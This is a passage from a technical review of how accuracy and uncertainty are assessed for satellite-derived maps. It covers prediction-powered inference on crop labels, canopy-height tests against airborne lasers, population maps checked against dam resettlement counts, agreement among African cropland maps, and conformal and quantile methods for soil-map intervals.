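| Block cross-validation (checkerboard) | +0.168 | +0.183 | +0.046 | +0.116 | +0.012 |
| kNNDM (distance on the ground) | +0.158 | +0.186 | −0.035 | +0.118 | +0.024 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | +0.067 | +0.058 | −0.032 | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| PPI | +0.065 | +0.065 | +0.048 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

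The largest average error was 0.18 under block cross-validation and 0.07 under PPI. Block cross-validation separates the test parcels from the training parcels, but if a team has labelled mostly large parcels, the test parcels are mostly large in every block. kNNDM, which matches distances, did not solve this problem either.

Importance-weighted cross-validation, which uses the same weights as PPI but not the model's predictions for unlabelled parcels, did almost as well. Over all rules and regions, the mean absolute error was 0.053 for random cross-validation and 0.016 for both weighted methods, so most of the improvement came from the weights. The predictions may add so little because they help only if the crop model's probabilities indicate where it is wrong, and those probabilities are probably a poor guide to that.

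A mapmaker has only one set of labels, so the error in a single run matters more than the average error over many runs. If one run is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low, the average error is zero, but both estimates are wrong. The typical error in a single run fell only from 0.057 with random cross-validation to 0.040 with PPI. On Osnabrück's worst rule, the typical error rose from 0.027 to 0.037 because there was little bias to remove and the weights added noise.

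PPI's 95% intervals contained the true score in 89% of the runs, and in 85% on the worst rules. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, explains one way this can happen. Weights based on known inclusion probabilities would make an average unbiased, but imperfect weights can leave an error that stays the same however often a team redraws its labels. The interval does not allow for this error, because a standard error measures only how much the estimate varies from one set of labels to another.

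The simulations partly support this explanation. When Zaytar and colleagues used the true weights, which no mapmaker would have, coverage on the worst rules rose to 94%. Across all runs it rose only to 90%, so imperfect weights are only part of the problem.

### What heavily weighted labels are worth

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, sometimes drastically. Suppose a team has ten labels, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20. The effective sample size is then

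(9 × 1 + 20)² / (9 × 1² + 20²) = 841 / 409 ≈ 2

So the ten labels give about as much information as two equally weighted ones. The heavy label carries 20/29 of the total weight, or 69%. If the model is right at the other nine, its estimated error rate is either zero or 69%, depending on whether it is also right at the heavy one.

Zaytar and colleagues compared weights estimated from the satellite embeddings with weights estimated from the feature behind each rule, such as parcel size, and with the true weights:

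| Basis of the weights in PPI | Average error, ignoring its sign | Typical error in one run | Effective sample size on the worst rules, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite embeddings | 0.016 | 0.040 | 48 to 95 |
| Feature behind the rule | 0.016 | 0.061 | 10 to 34 |
| True weights | 0.009 | 0.043 | As low as 12 |

A team that knew exactly how it had favoured some parcels would not have got a better estimate from a single survey. The true weights removed more of the bias, but they put so much of the total weight on a few labels that the extra noise cancelled the benefit. A large effective sample size does not guarantee a good estimate. Random cross-validation had the largest bias, even though it weights all 1,000 labels equally and so has an effective sample size of 1,000.

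### Roadside labels in Kenya

Zaytar and colleagues also applied PPI to three Kenyan datasets, where no register exists to check the results against. One comes from a project described in NASA Harvest's *Helmets Labeling Crops using Street2Sat*, which turns street-level images from helmet-mounted cameras into crop labels. The full *Helmets Kenya Crop Type Dataset* has 4,925 points from 16 counties, collected in 2021 and 2022.

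The team had 2,478 labels from this project for a region of one degree by one degree, about 110 km on each side. Each photograph supplied a crop label for the field in the picture and a non-crop label for the camera's position on the road, about 20 metres away. Trees cover 44% of the region, but all the non-crop labels were on roads, so a model can get a high score on this data by telling fields from roads.

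Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, block cross-validation gave 0.76, and PPI gave 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only 20, and 8 of them had half of the total weight.

The 0.93 is almost certainly too high for the region as a whole. The way the project collected its non-crop labels alone casts doubt on it, and PPI gave a lower score in all 30 repeat runs. But the true score could be quite far from 0.61. The interval comes from resampling the labels in blocks, and in the European simulations, intervals of this kind contained the true value in only 80% of runs on the worst rules. The European tests also involved an easier problem in some ways. The model there had to tell one crop from others, not crops from forest, grass and other land cover, and the parcels were larger than those of smallholder farmers.

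The weighting also only partly corrected the mix of land cover. Trees and shrubs cover 63% of the region but made up 14% of the labels before weighting and 89% of the total weight afterward. Grassland covers 20% of the region but had 0.8% of the weight. When the team matched each place in the region to the label with the most similar satellite embedding, the weighted labels represented the region less well than the unweighted ones.

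For the other two datasets, the correction changed the score by less than its margin of error. It raised the score by 0.02 for 1,720 crop and non-crop labels from a stratified survey by WorldCereal, and by 0.07 for 296 labels of maize and other crops from PlantVillage, whose collectors walked around the fields with a phone app. The effective sample sizes were 58 and 77. Both intervals also include an overstatement of more than 0.1, so these results do not show that the original scores were right.

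### Conditions that nobody labelled

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of PPI, notes that several extensions to non-random labels, like importance weighting, require every kind of case to have a real chance of getting a label. The European simulations met this condition because of the constant 0.002 in the sampling rule. A camera on a road cannot record the inside of a large forest. If the model mistakes some of that forest for cropland, there may be no label from similar conditions to reveal the error, however the labels are weighted.

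*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a model that classifies images of clothing and will also have to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Labelling some images of both kinds was enough to estimate its errors with the desired precision, but no number of upright images alone was enough. Thousands more roadside photographs from Kenya would have the same weakness. A few hundred random points in forest and grassland would be more useful, and people could label most of them from satellite images, as Waldner and colleagues assumed for land without crops. Someone would still have to visit fields out of sight of the road to learn which crops grow there.

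## Comparisons with independent surveys and with other maps

Sometimes other people have already measured the places a mapmaker cannot afford to visit. Foresters count trees, mapping agencies scan whole countries with airborne lasers, and dam builders count the villagers they have to move. These records can be good tests of a map because their errors are unlikely to match the map's.

### When a record can test a map

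A national forest inventory can be almost as good as a purpose-made sample. According to Sialelli and colleagues, a team can use the usual design-based methods to estimate a national forest map's accuracy from an inventory if it has randomly chosen plots and uses the map's definition of forest. People often use inventories to judge maps with other classes or a different extent, and the comparison then shows only how well the map and the inventory agree at the plots.

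The record must also be independent of the map. Researchers cannot use an inventory to test a biomass map trained on that inventory's plots, or a census to test a population map made from that census's totals.

Dates matter because a plantation can grow by several metres, or disappear, between an aerial survey and a satellite image. The spatial unit matters too. If 20-metre trees cover half of a 10-metre cell and the rest is bare, the average height is 10 metres and the maximum is 20. A map that shows 19 metres for that cell is 1 metre below the maximum but 9 metres above the average.

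Missing data can distort a comparison between maps. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) compares a new map with 10-metre cells to a global map with 1-metre cells, in which zero is a valid height and a separate code marks missing data. The team averaged the global map's heights within each 10-metre cell, including zeros but leaving out missing pixels, and used a cell only if at least 90% of it had data. Counting missing pixels as zeros would have made the global map's forests look too short.

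### Canopy height against airborne lasers

*Performance of global canopy height models across varied New Zealand vegetation types* (Ng, Sirguey and Redpath, 2025) tested three global maps of tree height against airborne laser surveys. An airborne laser scanner times the reflections of its pulses from the treetops and the ground, and the difference gives the height of the trees. Potapov and colleagues made the map with 30-metre cells, Lang and colleagues the one with 10-metre cells, and Tolan and colleagues the one with 1-metre cells.

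The test covered 11 regions totalling about 84,000 km². The laser data had a vertical accuracy of 0.2 metres or better. The team compared heights at 20,000 random points in five types of land cover, from gravel to native forest. All three maps had low R² values, so they captured little of the variation in height.

Which map did best depended on how the team summarised the laser heights in each cell. Potapov's map did best in short vegetation when compared with the average height. Lang's map improved when compared with the maximum height, especially in tall vegetation. Tolan's map had little bias in short vegetation but underestimated the height of tall trees. Ng and colleagues concluded that the maps could supplement but not replace New Zealand's existing carbon accounting methods. Some of the laser surveys ran until 2022 or 2023, while the maps show 2019 or 2020, so growth and felling probably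 account for a small part of the errors.

Tests elsewhere have also found large errors. *Residual Kriging for Regional-Scale Canopy Height Mapping* (2025) cites a validation of three global maps that found an RMSE of 9 to 18 metres and showed that the maps consistently underestimated the height of tall forest. Moudrý, Remelgado and colleagues write in *Spaceborne Canopy Height Products Should Be Complemented With Airborne Laser Scanning Data* (2026) that environmental and forestry work typically needs heights accurate to about 2 metres. *Super-Resolved Canopy Height Mapping from Sentinel-2 Time Series* (2025) found that, on a 580-hectare site in France, Lang's global map did worse than three maps designed for French forests.

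Newer global maps may be more accurate. *CHMv2* (2026) presents the successor to Tolan's map and reports an average error of 3.0 metres against airborne laser data, compared with 4.9 to 8.4 metres for older, coarser global maps. But the test data came from a held-back part of the developers' own laser collection. The test probably favoured CHMv2, because it was trained on airborne laser data and the older maps were trained on satellite laser readings.

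### ECHOSAT and the forests north of 51.6°

The opposite advantage appears in Pauls, Schrödter and colleagues' *ECHOSAT* (2026), which presents yearly global maps of tree height from 2018 to 2024. ECHOSAT is the map that Sialelli and colleagues contrast with WorldCereal, because the team tested its model on readings from GEDI, the same orbiting laser that had supplied the training data. For the test it set aside one random area of 960 by 960 metres in each of the tiles into which Sentinel-2 images are divided. The results for 2020, leaving out readings below 5 metres, were:

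| Map | Main source of training heights | Average error (metres) | RMSE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHOSAT | GEDI | 5.85 | 10.87 |
| The same group's 2024 map | GEDI | 6.85 | 11.76 |
| Lang and colleagues | GEDI | 7.97 | 11.99 |
| Potapov and colleagues | GEDI | 9.11 | 13.62 |
| Tolan and colleagues | Airborne laser | 11.89 | 16.13 |

The map trained mainly on airborne data came last. Some of its error may be due to a difference in how height is defined. GEDI's figure is close to the height of the tallest trees in a footprint about 25 metres wide, while a 1-metre map also includes the gaps between trees. The team converted that map to 10-metre cells by interpolation rather than taking the highest value in each cell.

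Test areas were at least 360 metres from training areas, because the correlation between GEDI heights stops falling at about that distance. The correlation there is still 0.55, which suggests that differences between districts account for roughly 55% of the variation in height. A model that predicted only each district's average height could therefore reach an R² of about 0.55. ECHOSAT's R² over all test readings was 0.77, only about 0.22 higher.

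Errors in GEDI itself are harder to detect with this test. Its pulses can fail to get through a dense canopy, so it records a tall tree as short. If this happens regularly in one kind of forest, the model will learn to predict heights that are too low there, and the held-back readings will seem to confirm them. Pauls and colleagues suspect that readings of zero under tall trees explain many of the largest errors. The table leaves out readings below 5 metres, so zero readings cannot explain its errors, though less extreme misreadings may contribute.

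GEDI's readings stop at 51.6° north, about the latitude of London, so the scores don't cover most of the forests of Canada, Scandinavia and Russia. The validation of an earlier European map by the same group, in *Capturing Temporal Dynamics in Large-Scale Canopy Tree Height Estimation* (2025), has the same gap, although the team chose 1,500 validation sites at random.

The only test of ECHOSAT against airborne data was in the Landes, a plantation forest in south-western France. Pauls and colleagues accept that this result does not apply to the rest of the world. They consider GEDI the most practical benchmark because airborne surveys are scattered and concentrated in well-studied regions. But much of the airborne data needed to check the map in northern Europe already exists. Moudrý and colleagues count about 30 European countries that have finished or nearly finished a national laser survey.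 Denmark and Estonia, which lie entirely north of the line, have scanned their whole territory more than once.

Repeated surveys would also help check the year-to-year changes in ECHOSAT, which GEDI is too sparse to test. Pauls and colleagues point out that the mapped forests grow steadily, as real ones do. This is weak evidence, because they trained the model to follow lines that rise by 0 to 3 metres a year except after a sudden loss. The map also shows tall trees growing more slowly than short ones, which is somewhat more persuasive because the training did not require it. Pauls and colleagues acknowledge that the changes still need checking against independent measurements.

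### Population maps and drowned villages

Global population maps spread census totals over small cells, using clues such as buildings and night-time lights. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen tested five of these maps against counts of people resettled for dams in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (2025). These counts do not come from censuses, and they are usually precise because dam companies pay compensation to the people they move, according to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*.

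The team overlaid the outlines of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries on population maps from five to nine years before each dam was finished, then added up the mapped people inside each outline. The outlines were on average 18.8% smaller than the reported reservoirs, so the team multiplied each total by 1/(1 − 0.188) ≈ 1.23. The bias is the mapped total minus the reported total over all reservoirs, as a share of the reported total. It ranged from −53% for the WorldPop map to −84% for the GHS-POP map.

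The paper concludes that even the best map underestimates the rural population by half. Taken literally, this would be extraordinary, because if the World Bank's figure of 3.24 billion rural people worldwide in 2010 were 53% too low, the true figure would be about 6.9 billion.

Makers of the maps object that the maps put people in the wrong place rather than leaving them out. In a *Reply to* the study, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2025) explain that the maps treat lakes as permanent and do not include buildings that have since been demolished or flooded. For example, the Na Hang reservoir in Vietnam displaced 4,000 people before its completion in 2008. Mapmakers who use later satellite data to map the year 2000 see a lake where the villages were, and assign the villagers to other cells in the same census district. The maps are therefore especially likely to be wrong at the reservoirs.

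WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* adds that the differences between the datasets largely disappear when the area extends 5 km beyond the reservoirs. This fits the idea that the maps put people in the wrong places, but it does not rule out a census undercount, because the maps all use census totals and would agree over larger areas even if the census had missed people.

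Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Billions uncounted?* that the project at Brombachsee in Germany took almost 30 years to complete, and that the authorities bought out residents early. A map that showed nobody there ten years before completion would have been right. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had tried an offset of 10 to 14 years and found that their conclusions held, but this would not cover such a long delay. Another German dam displaced only about 13 people, so an error of a few people is large as a percentage. Such small numbers make the results for individual countries unreliable, but they hardly affect the overall bias, which is calculated by comparing totals.

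China supplied 203 of the 307 reservoirs. Excluding them barely changes the average bias of the five maps, but the GRUMP map's bias shrinks from −66.9% to −12.2%, while WorldPop's grows from −53.4% to −71.2%. This undermines the study's advice to prefer WorldPop for global work. Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their reservoirs are not a representative sample of rural areas.

The study gives good evidence that the maps were wrong about these valleys, but not that billions of people are missing from the maps. The distinction makes little difference to a planner who uses such a map to count the people in one valley, because the count is wrong whether the map omits them or puts them a few kilometres away.

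### Eleven maps of African cropland

When no suitable record exists, a separate team can make one and use it to test many maps at once. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, tested 11 maps at 3,386 random points in eight countries. At least two people labelled each point from images without seeing the maps, and the team kept only the points on which all the labellers agreed. This probably makes the maps look slightly more accurate than they are.

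| Country | Pixels on which all 11 maps agree | Average accuracy | Average F1 for cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 69.9% | 92% | 0.21 |
| Kenya | 60.6% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Zambia | 49.5% | 94% | 0.58 |
| Tanzania | 44.4% | 82% | 0.62 |
| Uganda | 29.1% | 78% | 0.44 |
| Togo | 23.8% | 78% | 0.58 |
| Malawi | 21.8% | 81% | 0.60 |
| Rwanda | 15.8% | 76% | 0.71 |

The maps agreed most in Mali, where they were worst at detecting cropland, and least in Rwanda, where they were best. Only about 2% of the points in Mali were cropland, so the maps could easily agree that most of the country was not farmed. One map classified every test point in Mali as uncropped and was right at about 97% of them. Agreement tends to rise with accuracy in the table, but mostly because both depend on how much of a country is obviously not cropland.

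All 11 maps agreed on cropland in less than 0.5% of each country's area. Unanimity is a strict test, because one poor map is enough to prevent it, and one of the 11 found only 17% of Tanzania's cropland.

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. One map counts orchards and coffee and tea plantations as cropland, while WorldCover counts only annual crops. The two maps can therefore classify the same coffee plantation differently and both be correct by their own definitions. The maps also date from different years, between 2009 and 2020.

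WorldCover and GLAD had the highest average F1 of the individual maps, at 0.65. No map was best everywhere, and Kerner and colleagues advise users to test the candidates in their own region.

### What agreement and disagreement show

A little arithmetic shows why agreement is weak evidence. Suppose two maps divide land into cropland and everything else, using the same definition. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, D is the share of cells on which they disagree and S is the share on which both are wrong, then

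e₁ + e₂ = D + 2S

Comparing two maps shows how often they disagree, but not how often both are wrong. Suppose each map assigns every cell to one of two classes and is right in 80% of cells. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cells and they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every cell, although each is still right in only 80%.

Maps often make the same errors because their makers use the same satellite images, training labels or older maps. One of the 11 maps that Kerner and colleagues compared, by Nabil and colleagues, combines four products, three of which are also among the 11. A majority vote among the 11 therefore counts some evidence twice.

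In Rwanda, the average map was right at about three-quarters of the points. If 11 equally accurate maps had independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The actual vote was right 83% of the time, and two individual maps did better. Across all eight countries, the vote's average F1 was 0.65, no better than that of WorldCover or GLAD.

Disagreement is more informative. S cannot be negative, so the two error rates add up to at least D. If two maps disagree on 30% of cells, we know without any field visits that at least one of them is wrong in 15% or more. In 24% of Rwanda's pixels, the 11 maps split five to six. Unless these splits come from differences in definition or date, at least five maps are wrong in each of those pixels. Those errors alone bring the average error rate to at least 11%, and the reference points suggest that it is more than twice as high.

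Disagreement between maps also shows where to check them. In the African comparison, it was concentrated along the boundaries between farmed and unfarmed land. Kerner and colleagues suggest using the level of agreement to define strata for future random samples. These samples should include places where all the maps agree, because errors shared by all the maps occur only there.

### Maps built on the same embeddings

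Shared errors may become more common as mapmakers adopt ready-made satellite embeddings, such as those from AlphaEarth used in the crop register tests. If AlphaEarth gives two forest types nearly the same 64 numbers, every map based on those numbers alone will tend to confuse the two forest types, whoever trains the model.

Using AlphaEarth's embeddings also makes it harder to tell whether a test is independent. *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026) lists GEDI among the sources used to train AlphaEarth, along with satellite images, radar, climate data and Wikipedia text. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) adds land cover data to the list. A tree height map made from the embeddings may therefore share some of GEDI's errors even if its makers never used GEDI directly. Testing the map against GEDI readings would hide those errors. Comparing a land cover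 map made from the embeddings with an older land cover map could have the same problem.

Early tests of the embeddings are encouraging but limited. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews several. In one, adding satellite embeddings reduced prediction errors by 13.8 to 23.3%. Another tested land cover mapping in an area of only 19.3 km². *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) compares embeddings with ordinary features from the Sentinel satellites. The embeddings' advantage shrank when the researchers kept test points away from training points. The embeddings may partly indicate location, as the predictors did in the central African forest.

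Neither list of AlphaEarth's sources includes farmers' crop declarations or airborne laser surveys, so comparisons with these data should be more independent tests. *The global canopy atlas* brings together 3,458 airborne surveys covering 56,554 km² in all major biomes. Even this collection is not a random sample of the world's forests, because it includes only places where someone funded a survey.

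## Uncertainty maps and tests of their intervals

The tests described so far give an average error for a map or a region, but a farmer or forester usually wants to know how wrong the map could be at one place. An uncertainty map gives an error range or a confidence value for every cell. Soil maps often use a 90% prediction interval. If the interval for a field's soil pH runs from 5.3 to 7.1, there should be a 90% chance that the true pH lies in that range.

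The model calculates its own prediction intervals, so they can be wrong too, and few mapmakers check them. *Interpreting and evaluating digital soil mapping prediction uncertainty* (Lilburne, Helfenstein and colleagues) cites a review of 188 soil mapping papers. Only 18 gave prediction intervals, and only 8 of those reported how often the intervals contained the measured value.

### Noise and ignorance

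Predictions can be uncertain because the data are noisy. Two soil cores from the same field can differ, laboratories make errors, and haze alters satellite readings. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Predictions can also be uncertain because the training data have gaps or the model is unsuitable. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and new measurements in the right places can reduce it.

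A method can capture the uncertainty from natural variation but miss the uncertainty from a lack of samples, or the reverse. A model trained on thousands of bogs may give a wide range for a typical bog, where the depth changes every few metres, but a narrow range for a kind of ground that nobody has sampled, because the records it relies on there happen to be similar. Sialelli and colleagues want mapmakers to state which part of the total error their uncertainty layer leaves out.

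### Quantile regression forests

A quantile regression forest uses the same trees as an ordinary random forest, but it keeps the individual training values in a new cell's groups instead of averaging them. In each tree, the values in the cell's group share a total weight of 1, and the forest averages these weights over all the trees. The 90% interval runs from the value with 5% of the weight below it to the value with 95% below it. With 100 equally weighted values, that would be roughly from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest.

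This assumes the true value is like a random draw from those training values. The method captures noise fairly well, because variable soils produce a wide spread. It is poor at showing where the model lacks relevant training data, because a cell in unfamiliar conditions is still assigned to some group. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, warn that the intervals are not trustworthy when the forest extrapolates.

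Other models can learn the limits directly. To learn the 95% limit, training penalises a limit that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This raises the limit until only about 5% of the training values lie above it, but that share may differ in new data.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on different random resamples of the data, or on the same data from different random starting points. The mapmaker runs them all and treats their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. Lang and colleagues, who made one of the global canopy height maps tested in New Zealand, also had each neural network predict the variance of the noise. If network i predicts a height μᵢ with a noise variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the N heights, the total variance is

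σ² = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the noise and the second is the disagreement among the ten networks. The team had to run all ten over the whole world, which took a lot of computation.

Disagreement among the models is informative only if they make different errors. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same biases, so they can agree on a wrong answer, as maps built from shared sources do. Resampling helps less when the data are clustered. If a hundred plots lie side by side, every resample contains many of them, so all the models learn much the same thing. Sialelli and colleagues conclude that clustering both inflates accuracy scores and makes an ensemble's spread too narrow.

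### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can put an interval around the output of any model. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Set aside some reference points as a calibration set and train the model on the rest.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error at each calibration point, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
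4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the limits of a 90% interval.

Suppose there are 99 calibration points and the 90th smallest error is 40 cm. The interval for every cell is then its predicted peat depth plus or minus 40 cm. If a new cell's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 calibration errors, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no larger than 40 cm. This holds even for a poor model, though the intervals will be wide.

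The assumption about ranks is called exchangeability. It holds despite spatial autocorrelation if a team draws the calibration points at random from the map and the new cell is also chosen at random, just as autocorrelation does not bias a random test sample. Sialelli and colleagues write that autocorrelation violates the assumption, which is true when the calibration points are clustered. Few teams have a random sample, so for most maps the guarantee does not strictly hold.

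### Counting hits and measuring width

A team tests the intervals by counting how often they contain reference values the model has not seen. This share, called coverage, should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow, and higher coverage means they are too wide. With 100 independent test points, correct 90% intervals will usually have a measured coverage between 84% and 96%.

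Intervals can have the right coverage and still be wrong. In *Validation of uncertainty predictions in digital soil mapping* (2023), Schmidinger and Heuvelink pointed out that if 9% of the true values lie below the intervals and 1% above them, coverage is still 90%, although both limits are too high. They recommend testing each limit separately. Intervals with about the right coverage can also be useless, as when a model ignores its predictors and gives every place the range of the middle 90% of the training data.

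The interval score combines coverage with width. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. For a pH interval from 5.3 to 7.1, a true pH of 6.5 scores 1.8, and a true pH of 7.3 scores 1.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.8. A lower average score is better.

Schmidinger and Heuvelink applied these tests to 2,016 topsoil samples from Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They split the samples at random 25 times, each time training five models on three quarters of the samples and testing them on the rest. For pH, the model that ignored its predictors had good coverage, but its intervals were on average 36% wider than the other models' intervals. A neural network had the narrowest 99% intervals, but they contained only about 80% of the measurements. The quantile regression forest had one of the two best overall scores, and its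 intervals were somewhat too wide at middle levels but about right at 90%.

The separate tests of each limit showed that kriging set the limits of its 10% intervals for soil carbon too high. About 49% of the measurements lay below the lower limit, where 45% should have been, and 60% lay below the upper limit instead of 55%. The intervals still contained about 11% of the measurements, close to the intended 10%, so a test of that share alone would not have revealed the problem.

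### SoilGrids in two countries

SoilGrids 2.0, a set of global soil maps with 250-metre cells, uses quantile regression forests to give a 90% interval for each soil property at six depths. When its makers tested the intervals by cross-validation, those for most properties contained between 88% and 92% of the held-out measurements. Exceptions included sand, at 79%, and silt and clay, at about 96%.

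Lilburne and colleagues tested the intervals for sand, silt and clay against soil samples that the makers had not used, from the Netherlands and New Zealand. SoilGrids had about 950 Dutch soil profiles to learn from and at most 13 from New Zealand, so its predictions there depend almost entirely on soils in other countries. The table gives the range of coverage over the five depth layers in the top metre:

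| Soil component | Worldwide cross-validation | Netherlands, new samples | New Zealand, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 78–82% | 77–88% | 62–70% |
| Silt | 95–96% | 94–97% | 75–84% |
| Clay | 95–96% | 95–97% | 95–99% |

In New Zealand, SoilGrids overestimated the sand content of the top 5 cm by 27 percentage points on average, with an RMSE of 34 points, so the bias accounts for nearly two thirds of the mean squared error. Part of the bias may come from differing definitions of sand, since a particle 0.04 mm across counts as sand in Australia but as silt in most other countries. But Lilburne and colleagues compared two of these definitions on New Zealand soils and found that the sand content changed by only about 4 points. Whatever the cause, a random forest trained on biased records reproduces the bias in both limits of its intervals.

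The Dutch results also show why the test data have to be new. The intervals for sand looked too wide at the places used for training, where they contained 93 to 97% of the measurements, but they were too narrow at the new places. Lilburne and colleagues cite an even larger gap for pH, where coverage was 71% in the Netherlands and 90% in the worldwide cross-validation. The new samples were not random in either country, so all these figures describe the sampled places better than the whole land area.

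### When 90% is right only on average

Intervals can be right for a map as a whole and badly wrong in part of it. Suppose a region is four fifths lowland and one fifth upland, and conformal prediction gives every cell a peat depth plus or minus 50 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 23 cm in the lowland and 57 cm in the upland, the intervals contain 97% of the true values in the lowland and 62% in the upland. Overall coverage is

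0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%

The map passes the test, although more than a third of the upland values lie outside their intervals. The upland has a fifth of the cells but three quarters of the misses. To contain 90% of the values in each area, the intervals would have to be plus or minus 38 cm in the lowland and 94 cm in the upland.

Conformal prediction allows this because it guarantees only that a cell picked at random from the whole map has a 90% chance of being covered. Coverage in the upland can be much lower if coverage in the lowland is high enough to keep the average at 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99 random points, the true coverage can easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

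Coverage is even lower when the calibration points are clustered. If only 5% of them lie in the upland, the method gives about 40 cm instead of 50, and coverage falls to 84% over the whole map and to 52% in the upland. A test on points with the same clustering would still show 90% coverage.

A team can find the problem by checking how often the intervals contain the true value on each type of land, but the result depends on how it groups the places. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that for trees over 30 metres tall, the upper limit, which should exceed 95% of true heights, exceeded fewer than 70%. When the team grouped the same data by predicted height, coverage was good in every group. Both results can be true because selecting the tallest trees also selects those that the model underestimated. The intervals are reasonable for someone reading a height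 off the map, but a forester looking for the tallest trees should expect many of them to exceed the upper limit.

### Local and spatial conformal methods

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each type of land separately. Hints, Aunap and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping*, tried this on 1,004 measurements of soil carbon in Estonia. They started with a quantile regression forest and corrected its intervals by conformal prediction. For each measurement y and predicted interval from a to b, they calculated

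s = max(a − y, y − b)

which is positive if y lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. They took the 90% cut-off of these scores, subtracted it from every lower limit and added it to every upper one. This widens intervals that are too narrow and narrows those that are too wide, while places with variable soils keep wider intervals than others.

In five-fold cross-validation, the uncorrected forest's intervals covered 92% of the measurements and the corrected ones covered 90%. But the corrected intervals contained all 35 wetland measurements, which suggests that they were too wide for wetlands. When the team calculated a separate correction for each type of land use, wetland coverage fell to 89%, and the average width of the wetland intervals fell from 40 to 30 percentage points of carbon. This improvement rests on very few data, because coverage differs by only four samples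 (35 against 31) and the 90% cut-off is the third largest of 35 calibration errors.

Hints and colleagues also tested a more flexible method, published by Cabezas and colleagues in 2025, which trains a second random forest to predict the size of the errors from the predictors. Its overall coverage was 94%, but its intervals were too wide where predicted carbon was low and too narrow where it was medium to high. The intervals also extend equally far above and below the prediction, which does not suit a quantity that cannot fall below zero. None of the five methods tested produced narrow intervals. On arable land, the average interval was about four times as wide as the median prediction.

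Other methods use location. Localized conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration points near the new cell. According to Sialelli and colleagues, it keeps the average guarantee and adds local ones under further assumptions, but nobody has yet worked out how to run it for a global map.

Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, take the correlation between errors into account. If the model has underestimated air pollution at three nearby stations, it has probably done so at the new place too. Their method predicts part of the error in this way, and the remaining error varies less, so the intervals can be narrower. They prove that the intervals have exactly the stated coverage for any arrangement of points, even clustered ones, if the mapmaker has described the correlation correctly and the errors follow a distribution from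 a family that includes the normal. Describing the correlation correctly is a strong condition, since the mapmaker has to estimate it from the same sparse data. On a national map of fine-particle pollution, the method gave narrower intervals within the monitoring network and identified regions where coverage might fail.

These methods can reduce the unevenness, but they need local data or an assumption that replaces them. *GeoDose-CP* (2026) presents another local conformal method for satellite data. Its coverage on real data varied substantially, depending partly on the prediction model, and the paper states that the results do not support a claim of 90% coverage everywhere.

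### Overlapping patches and regional totals

The way a team assembles a map can also make the ranges too narrow. Many neural networks process satellite images in square patches and are least reliable near the edges of each patch. To avoid visible seams, some teams let the patches overlap and average the predictions, giving more weight to the patch whose centre is closer. It is tempting to average the variances in the same way, but this leaves out the disagreement between the patches. The correct formula is the one for ensembles, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1:

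σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

Suppose two patches with equal weights predict tree heights of 12 and 20 metres for the same cell, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The average prediction is 16 metres. Averaging the variances gives a standard deviation of 2 metres and a 90% interval from 12.7 to 19.3 metres, which contains neither prediction. Adding the variance between the two predictions gives a total variance of 4 + 16 = 20, a standard deviation of about 4.5 metres, and a 90% interval from 8.6 to 23.4 metres.

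Sialelli and colleagues expect the omission to matter most at forest edges and other abrupt transitions, where predictions from overlapping patches tend to differ. The formula is imperfect because overlapping patches share most of their input, so their predictions may contain the same error. Some teams avoid averaging. For the first of the maps that led to ECHOSAT, the team predicted patches of 512 by 512 pixels and kept only the central 312 by 312. WorldCereal classifies every pixel separately, so it has no patches to combine.

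Adding up cells is another source of false confidence. If a forest has 10,000 cells, each with a biomass error of 80 tonnes per hectare, the error of their average is only 0.8 tonnes per hectare when the errors are independent, but about 25 when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1. Sialelli and colleagues describe a study of forest biomass in New York State by Johnson and colleagues, in which correlated errors were the largest source of uncertainty for most land parcels. An uncertainty map does not show these correlations, so a user cannot work out the range for a parcel or a country from the cell values alone.

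### Model uncertainty and accuracy

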